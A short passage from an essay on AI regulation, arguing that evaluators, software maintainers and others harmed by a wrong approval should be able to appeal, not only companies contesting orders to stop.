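For AI, people who might be harmed by a wrong approval should also be able to appeal. A company has reason to contest an order to stop but will not contest permission to continue, so if only companies could appeal, reviewers would correct excessive caution more often than excessive risk. An embedded evaluator who thought the agency had misread a test, or software maintainers who had not finished their repairs, should be able to ask for the same quick hearing.
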